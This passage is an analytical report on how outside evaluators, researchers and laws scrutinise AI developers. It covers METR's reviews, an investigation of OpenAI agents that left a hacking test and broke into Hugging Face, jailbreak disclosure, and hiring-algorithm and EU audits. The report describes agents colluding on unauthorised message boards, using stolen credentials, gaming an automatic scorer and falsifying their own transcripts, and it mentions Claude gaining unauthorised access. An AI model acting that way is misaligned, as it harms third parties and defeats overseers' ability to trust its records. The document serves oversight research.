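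This is close to what METR had recommended, but Anthropic did not attribute the change to METR, and the two figures may not cover the same systems. Running so many agents also gave Anthropic its own reasons to monitor them. METR also reports that the exercises testing internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI found new vulnerabilities at both. METR probably had some influence on Anthropic's monitoring, but the public record does not show how much.

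The clearest effect on Anthropic's conduct came from preparing for METR's review, before METR had examined anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic told the affected parties, then extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

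The connection to METR is unusually direct in this case because Anthropic says when and how it noticed that transcripts were missing. The company might have found them eventually, but it had already published its account of the incidents and had no obvious reason to keep looking. Much of the value of an outside investigation may come from the developer having to organize its records.

The record on training is discouraging. In the pilot review, METR had urged Anthropic to avoid unnecessary pressure on its models' reasoning, and welcomed the steps the company had suggested toward that. Yet the August 2026 report discloses further pressure of this kind, and thezvi says Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to grading "quite a lot". Whether this happened by choice or by mistake, METR's advice was not enough to prevent it. The reviews may have made Anthropic more willing to admit the problem,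 which is useful to outsiders but does not make the reasoning more trustworthy.

None of the five reviews records Anthropic delaying a release because of METR. A delay was unlikely because METR was judging reports about models that Anthropic was already using, and Anthropic had been selling one of them, Opus 4.6, for weeks. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 within days of the acceleration assessment, but METR had not advised against the release. METR has never concluded that an Anthropic model was too dangerous to use, so it remains unknown whether Anthropic would hold back a model after such a finding, or whether it would keep working with METR.

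## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly concerned harm that AI models might do in the future. In July 2026, OpenAI's models harmed another company, and OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident during its own investigation.

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of tests called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. It intended each agent to work in isolation, but some began communicating on an unauthorised message board, left the test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its report, OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July and acknowledges that agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence linking the attack to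 its agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

### The terms of the investigation

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 in free credits to analyse the data with OpenAI's models.

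OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself encourage the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last of the seven questions to be included. The other six resemble questions in a guide METR had already published on investigating such incidents. But the seven questions omit three topics from that guide: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how their training produced the behaviour. The agreement also ruled out assessing OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat.

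The investigators could examine only events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Because nearly all of the investigation's seven questions concern the models and most of the excluded topics concern the company, it could establish what the agents did but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

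OpenAI let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It had demanded more control in June, when METR (2026) disclosed that its entire post about GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. Still, almost everything the investigators learned in August was non-public, so OpenAI could in theory have redacted most of their findings.

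OpenAI used this power much more sparingly. The largest restriction was on direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures, and details of how it had trained the main model.

The investigators negotiated with OpenAI over how to describe its redactions. They opened the report with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. If the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe an important redaction, readers would have learned of it from this statement, which gave OpenAI a reason to agree.

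### How the investigators' access grew

The original plan was for a single visit of two days. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away, even from its own researchers. (GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other 5%.)

For the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so agents that stayed out of it would rarely appear. The sample is therefore useful for reconstructing the attack, but not for estimating how many of the agents on the message board chose to join in.

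In the first version of their report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back. In the second version, they noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then invited them a third time and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had selected these by a simpler rule meant to capture every agent that had used the main message board.

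| Visit | Purpose | Transcripts available | Limit on AI analysis (tokens per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | Original investigation | about 285 | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | Questions about the data; more experiments | about 285 | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | Filling gaps in the data | about 1,300 | 400 million |

Wijk and colleagues tested the final set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that agents in their data produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Because some transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of what the agents did there.

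The extra visits also corrected at least one misunderstanding. The investigators had thought a term in the messages referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

The investigators were free to describe gaps in the records they received. This probably helped them get more data, because a published complaint would have embarrassed OpenAI. But OpenAI could have refused, and the investigators credit it with sharing more than it first planned.

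Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged 2 million, one person reading full-time would need more than 60 years to finish them. The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made some serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying to them, but were not confident they would have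 noticed.

Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt admitting afterwards that there was a lack of good ways to understand or oversee many agents working together. Longer visits would have allowed more checking by hand, but three people could not have read everything in any realistic number of days.

### What the outsiders added

OpenAI's own report, published the same day, gives a detailed technical history of the break-in and the company's response, while Wijk and colleagues concentrate on how the agents behaved as a group. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. More than 90% of the agents that had already been using the board for at least four hours joined quickly.

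The reports also explain the attack differently. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the tests, and says they went to Hugging Face because they inferred it might hold relevant material, including solutions. The outside investigators found that the agents mainly wanted to know how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and were already confident of this.

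In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, about 60 focused mainly on the scorer and about 30 on solutions or other agents' work. These figures are rough because an AI agent sorted the sample and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. OpenAI does discuss cheating on tests among its lessons from the incident, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

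Altering the record of its own actions is a more serious problem for auditors than a model stealing an answer, because it damages the evidence they use rather than spoiling one test. The outside investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified part of the record. All the cases they found were small experiments. The agents' stated aim was always to deceive the automatic scorer, never a person, but human investigators rely on the same records.

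Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help the others cheat. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

OpenAI's report contains the more important evidence about the company's conduct. OpenAI discloses that an internal team noticed the agents' message board and forbidden internet use in May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had identified and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the events that led to the Hugging Face attack began the next day. The company concedes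 that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. Readers therefore have an independent account of what the agents were thinking, but OpenAI is the only source for why its staff let the tests continue.

The two documents are also not fully independent, since OpenAI acknowledges that the outside investigation informed its own analysis. Comparing them probably understates what the outside investigators contributed, because some of their findings may have improved OpenAI's report.

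### Softening and its critics

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They say these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", and that they stand by their "substantive claims and conclusions".

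Models of repeated access predict that an evaluator will soften a report to keep its own access. The investigators worried more broadly that a harsh report could discourage other developers from inviting anyone to investigate their own incidents. An evaluator that never expected to work with OpenAI again would therefore still have had a reason to soften its report.

OpenAI also gave feedback that went beyond redactions, and in response the investigators corrected the report and edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these edits must have made it more accurate. But changing emphasis and tone is also the easiest way for an evaluator to soften a report without changing a fact, and the public has no earlier draft to compare with the final report.

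Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study", citing the investigators' short visits and reliance on AI agents. Other critics thought the scope was a bigger problem, because the agreement did not let the three investigators examine the takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure by the agents under investigation. OpenAI did hire outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its own investigation. Some argued that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation limits the questions, can redact the answers and decides whether to invite the investigators again. They thought OpenAI had gained good publicity without facing the scrutiny of an outside investigation.

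Wijk and colleagues defend the exercise as "an excellent precedent". They emphasise that OpenAI brought them in early, answered their questions during an unusually busy period, and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI says it is being open about the incident to help the whole industry learn.

The critics are right about independence, but they undervalue what the investigators found. OpenAI had little commercial reason to publicize that hundreds of its agents had conspired to cheat, and the investigation is outsiders' only source for much of this. The report is good evidence about the agents, but it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI manages them responsibly.

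OpenAI benefits from having allowed the investigation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that in November the company cited its years of work with outside evaluators, including this investigation. The article also reports that California had just sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". If California can prove this, the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded perhaps the most important question, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

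### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers who had important roles in the investigation. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company.

In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. He says OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

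Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The three fired researchers wrote in a letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

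OpenAI says an internal investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

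The public cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has released nothing that would let anyone check its accusation, and the three may not know everything the company found. Both sides could be partly right. An employee might break a legitimate rule while trying to help METR, and a company might enforce that rule more strictly against a persistent critic.

The dismissals can discourage other employees whichever account is true. Employees who know that three colleagues lost their jobs over outside contacts, but not what they did wrong, will probably avoid even conversations the company allows. Wang warned that employees who work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how its staff may work with such groups.

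They also asked it to honour its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it strongly agreed. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have expressed support whether or not it was sincere. Thezvi thinks OpenAI can reassure its staff only with signals that require a sacrifice or are credible for some other reason.

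Evaluators can request a record only if they know or guess that it exists, so they need employees who feel free to talk. During the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had assembled the data. One researcher helped them examine about 18.8 million other entries in the system that hosted the message board, to check for missing messages.

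Staff also told the investigators things that the seven questions did not cover. Several said that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Another said that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why they accepted assignments from agents they had just encountered. The investigators could report both points but not pursue them. A contractual right to every transcript would not have replaced these conversations.

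### OpenAI's work with evaluators since the dismissals

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far. On 16 November OpenAI named METR as one of four evaluators, despite an embarrassing report and a dispute about contact with METR. But the report had not judged OpenAI's conduct, and by November the company was under heavy pressure to admit evaluators. ITPro quotes OpenAI as linking the new assessments to its commitments under the White House accord. It is still unclear whether OpenAI would invite back an evaluator that blamed its managers.

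The new projects take up some questions that the August investigation left out. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of study, including whether training encourages models to undermine their developer's control and whether models do so during internal use. METR will search for misbehaviour during training, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Both projects should reveal more about how such behaviour arises than a one-week investigation could.

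Neither project re-examines the incident itself. According to thezvi, METR had asked to analyse OpenAI's internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face incident as its example, but OpenAI agreed to much narrower work.

OpenAI's list of approved interviewees gives staff a clearer but restrictive rule about talking to Apollo. Employees on the list can show that the company authorised the conversation, but anyone else who notices a problem can discuss it in substance with Apollo only if OpenAI knows. OpenAI told the US broadcaster NPR that it has a process for evaluators to obtain official statements about what they learn informally. But if staff told Apollo today about an earlier series of message boards, as they told the August investigators, Apollo could not publish this based only on what they said.

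Transluce may examine the company itself more closely in its second assessment, planned for early 2027. The assessment would last about eight weeks, and thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it would include information on how test results inform model release decisions. None of the seven questions in the Hugging Face investigation were about how OpenAI made its decisions.

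## Scrutiny by outsiders without special access

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce can examine OpenAI from the inside because OpenAI agreed to give them access. Other outsiders act without asking a company's permission: they test products it already sells, publish documents its staff leak, or complain in public. No contract lets the company choose their questions or redact their answers, although it can close their accounts or sue them.

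### The Gender Shades audit

The best measurement of what uninvited scrutiny achieves comes from tests of face-analysis software, some years before today's frontier models. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, with the same access as any software developer. For the audit, called Gender Shades, they assembled photographs of members of parliament, of whom 45% were women and 46% had darker skin. In some standard collections, only about 5% of the faces had darker skin. All three programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

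Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017 with the company names left out, then published it with the names in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a second audit, conducted in August 2018, of the same companies and two others.

| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
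|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 points |

IBM released a new version in 66 days, and the other two named companies took a little over six months. IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates.

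Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, which weakens the comparison. They may also have improved, but probably by less than the named companies. Of those companies, IBM improved the least on darker-skinned women, by 17.7 percentage points. Amazon still got 31.4% of these faces wrong in 2018, so to have improved as much as IBM, it would have had to start at 49%, about as bad as tossing a coin. Kairos would have had to start at 40%, worse than any of the named companies.

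That still does not prove that naming the companies caused the difference. A controlled test would have chosen which companies to name at random. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its product, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. With only five companies, the named ones may have had more money for new training data, or updates already under way. There is good evidence that the audit made them act sooner, but the size of its effect is unknown.

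The companies also fixed the specific task the audit had measured. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It found 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A company's own retest can also understate its errors. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for its worst group on a replica of the test, but it counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. The second audit counted every answer and found 17%.

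Gender Shades invited comparison between companies, which METR avoided doing in its report on four AI developers. From Gender Shades, a customer could see which product was worst, and each company could see what its rivals had fixed.

### Terms of use, bans and lawsuits

The auditors had little need to break any rules, because they used face-analysis products for their intended purpose of classifying photographs. But testing whether a chatbot will help build a weapon requires asking it to, which the terms of use forbid.

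*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examines the policies of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The terms generally let a developer close a researcher's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. The researcher then also loses a tool needed for other work. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. An artist investigating plagiarism in Midjourney's images lost one account after another. Replacing accounts repeatedly soon costs hundreds of dollars.

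Lawsuits are a less likely but more frightening threat. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and copyright law allows them to sue people who bypass technical protections. Whether either law applies to a jailbreak is unclear. But when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A university researcher without a newspaper's lawyers might well drop such research.

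According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers respond by choosing tamer subjects or by showing their findings only to close contacts. The evidence is informal conversations among people who do such research and want the rules changed, so they may have dwelt on bad experiences. But the conversations left out everyone who was too worried to start such research.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

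Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue good-faith researchers and waives the parts of its terms that would forbid their work. In return, the researchers report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. A developer could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers and answer for any misuse, or it could offer an independently reviewed appeal to anyone it suspends.

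Much depends on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic kept that decision entirely to themselves, which left a researcher with an embarrassing finding little better off than before. Under the proposal, good faith would be judged afterwards by the researcher's conduct, in court if necessary. However, no developer can promise immunity from prosecution, and in some places generating certain images is a crime even as a test.

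After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety, a small example of uninvited researchers changing a developer's policy.

In 2025 a larger group, again including Shayne Longpre, focused on how to report and respond to flaws in AI models. The group repeated the call for safe harbours and proposed a standard report form and a central body to pass reports on and track the response, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). A flaw in one model often affects others, so a researcher who emails only one company leaves the rest exposed.

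In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, a form for reporting AI flaws (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). It asks six required questions and prepares one report for every organisation affected. At its release it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few recipients. Anthropic and Google were among those consulted on the design, but that does not oblige either company to act on the reports it receives.

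Legal protection has advanced less evenly. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report software flaws, launched a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), companies that adopt it agree not to sue, grant limited exemptions from their terms, and support researchers if a third party sues them over authorised work. Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* noted at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of outside research through their own programmes.

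Developers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) make a firmer promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who observe certain conditions. They also promise not to delay publication by more than 30 business days under normal circumstances. But the developer selects these evaluators from applicants, using criteria it publishes, so someone who starts testing without being selected gets no such promise. Mondaq's *AI Act* reports that Meta refused to sign the code.

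Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that in August, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get consent before publishing. Anthropic's agreement covered even flaws it had already fixed. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence that a jailbreak could extract step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

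Keeping a jailbreak secret makes sense while it still works, but once the developer has fixed it, a permanent ban on mentioning it mostly protects the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their findings in general terms after the fix, and tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

Anthropic already runs a programme along these lines for cyberattacks. Anyone can report a jailbreak of its Fable 5 model without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other developers about it, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The company set this up after an alleged jailbreak led the US government to cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The restrictive terms remained for biological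 weapons, which are at least as dangerous as cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude, plausibly, that outside pressure explains the difference better than the level of risk does.

### What happened to research on social media

Researchers studying social media also depended on the companies' goodwill. Facebook gave academics a large dataset on how its users shared and viewed links. In 2021, after an Italian researcher noticed that the numbers did not match a report Facebook had published, the company admitted that the data left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings were unclear. By then, others had spent months or years on the faulty data. Facebook called the omission an error, and it may have been, but researchers who can see only what a company gives them have few ways to detect an error or a deception.

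CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Facebook's parent company Meta, showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Journalists used it to report on misinformation, often to Meta's embarrassment. Meta closed it in August 2024, a few months before a US presidential election. Academics and nonprofits had to apply to use its replacement, which excluded most newsrooms. Meta thus ended many people's access at once without having to accuse anyone of misusing the tool or expel individual critics.

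Meta's study of the 2020 US election was a much more serious attempt at openness. Two professors led the outside team and chose 15 more academics to join it. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) emphasises that the company did not pay them. The team altered what some users saw and measured the effects. Removing reshared posts, for example, did not reduce polarisation but left users knowing less about politics.

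Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed Meta's 2020 US election research project throughout. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, and found that Meta mostly kept its promises. Yet Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* quotes his conclusion that the project was not a model for later ones, because it offered "independence by permission". According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Meta said it had no power to suppress results, but it was closely involved in shaping the questions and methods. That involvement could influence what the studies found without Meta suppressing any results.

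Something similar happened in the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI permitted an honest account of its agents but kept its own decisions out of scope. Neither Meta nor OpenAI had to falsify anything. Researchers in the EU have since gained a legal right to some platform data, but elsewhere companies still decide whether to repeat such an exercise.

### When uninvited pressure worked

In 2025, Reuters obtained an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say, including romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages allowing such conversations after Reuters asked about them. An evaluator with access only to the chatbots might have caught one behaving badly, but could not have shown that Meta's written rules allowed it. Reuters did not need Meta's agreement, but it relied on a leak and could not choose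 which documents leaked.

In late 2026, public complaints got Google to change one of its penalties. Its automatic filters had locked developers who were experimenting with its AI products out of their entire Google accounts, including email. TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* reports that Google admitted some of the bans were mistaken. It rewrote the terms of Antigravity, its coding app, so that users who break them lose access only to Antigravity. The people complaining were customers, many of whom said they would take their work elsewhere, and they wanted their accounts back more than they wanted to expose a safety problem. The change still makes it less risky for researchers to test Antigravity.

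Both companies could fix the problem quickly and easily, by deleting a few passages or narrowing a penalty, so neither case shows that uninvited critics can delay the release of a profitable model. Former staff have had less success so far. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October got little more than a statement that the company agreed with their requests.

### Invited and uninvited scrutiny compared

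| | Invited evaluators | Uninvited outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Unreleased models, internal records and staff, within an agreed scope | Public products, downloadable models and whatever leaks |
| Independence | They want another invitation, and the developer may redact their reports | No redactions, but they may fear bans or lawsuits |
| Breadth | A few teams answering agreed questions | Many people, any subject, several companies at once |
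| Resistance to withdrawal | Weak, especially when a contract ends | Strong for products on sale, weak for special tools and leaks |

The clearest advantage of invited evaluators is depth. Nobody outside OpenAI could have discovered from its public models that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. The auditing experiments also found that black-box tests of a public product miss many hidden flaws. But uninvited researchers can examine every layer of a model whose weights are available to download. Longpre and colleagues observe that much early safety testing used Meta's Llama models because researchers could run them on their own machines, without an account that could be suspended. Llama 2's licence still ended for any user who sued Meta claiming that the model or its outputs infringed the user's intellectual property.

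Uninvited critics can be unreliable even though they are independent of the developer. A journalist wants a story, and someone who posts a jailbreak online may want attention. But other people with the same access can correct their mistakes, which is seldom possible with an embedded evaluator's findings. Uninvited outsiders are also numerous enough to cover languages, professions and uses that a small team would never think to test.

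Developers cannot easily withdraw access from outsiders who test their publicly available models. A developer can ban one tester, but it cannot exclude everyone who might test a model without also turning away paying customers. Meta could close CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public social media posts, more easily because its income did not depend on it. A company that keeps its most capable model for internal use loses sales, but it also prevents anyone it has not invited from testing that model.

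## Audits and data access required by law

A developer can refuse outsiders access to its strongest model, but a legislature can require that access. New York City has required yearly audits of hiring software since 2023, so researchers and state officials have had time to check how companies responded.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Every year they must have an independent auditor measure whether the tool favours people of one sex, race or ethnicity. They must post the results on their websites and tell applicants about the tool.

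The main statistic is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination in US employment law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a very low ratio still complies as long as it publishes the ratio.

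In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers about four months after the law took effect. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The figures don't establish that nearly every employer was breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily, for example by giving its score more weight than any other criterion, and the employer decides whether it does. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing audit may mean that the employer has no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, or is hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers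 that answered a follow-up enquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Some employers probably were hiding bad results. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, fell below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. Dye's model of disclosure predicts this behavior when outsiders can't tell who holds evidence. An employer's lawyer might reasonably advise risking the fine for not publishing, which Wright and colleagues put at a maximum of $547,500 a year, because a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone sue for discrimination.

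Employers also had little reason to expect a fine. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached it. The department had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

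Legislators writing rules for frontier developers have avoided the worst of the city's difficulty by using numerical thresholds to define who is covered. In California and Illinois, a large frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company could dispute its figures, but it can't avoid coverage by redescribing how much it relies on its software.

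### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives auditors and regulators much stronger rights over online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each platform must pay for an independent audit every year, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and give the auditor access to its data and premises. If the auditor's opinion is not wholly positive, the platform has a month to explain what it will change, or why it won't.

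Platforms may remove confidential passages from the published audit, but they must send the complete version to the European Commission and the national regulator. This lets a platform protect its trade secrets from competitors while the authorities can still see the associated risks.

The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Several platforms received negative overall opinions, which can result from failing a single obligation. So auditors will sometimes fail the company that hires and pays them, at least when the law specifies what they have to check. Auditors can more easily be strict about whether a platform has a working complaints form than about whether it has correctly judged its effect on elections, and frontier AI audits would involve many judgements of the second kind.

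The Act also lets researchers approved by a national regulator request non-public data to study risks to society. Qualifying researchers don't need this approval for data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for its misleading blue check marks, its deficient archive of advertisements, and terms that barred eligible researchers from collecting its public data. The fine gives researchers some protection against the kind of unilateral closure that ended CrowdTangle. But it came two years after the Commission opened formal proceedings, and a frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time.

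### The EU's code for AI models

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can meet their obligations by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), but the Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer may demonstrate compliance in some other way.

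According to Technology's Legal Edge, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, a requirement that was kept despite earlier talk of dropping it. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes exceptions for developers whose model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies and for those that can't find a qualified evaluator.

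The exceptions for similar models and for failing to find an evaluator could both weaken the rule considerably. The comparison between models relies partly on similar benchmark scores, which are poor evidence of similar safety if one of the models behaves better when it detects a test. If a developer offers evaluators a short visit on harsh terms, the few qualified organisations may all decline. A regulator would have to examine those terms to tell whether evaluators were really scarce or the developer had deliberately made the offer unattractive.

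The Code also requires "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not define it precisely. It accepts current best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose matching these, in that order, to their black-box, grey-box and white-box levels of access. The Code does not oblige regulators to adopt that reading, but if they did, a developer could satisfy the Code with black-box access for a minor update and would have to offer more for a large jump in ability.

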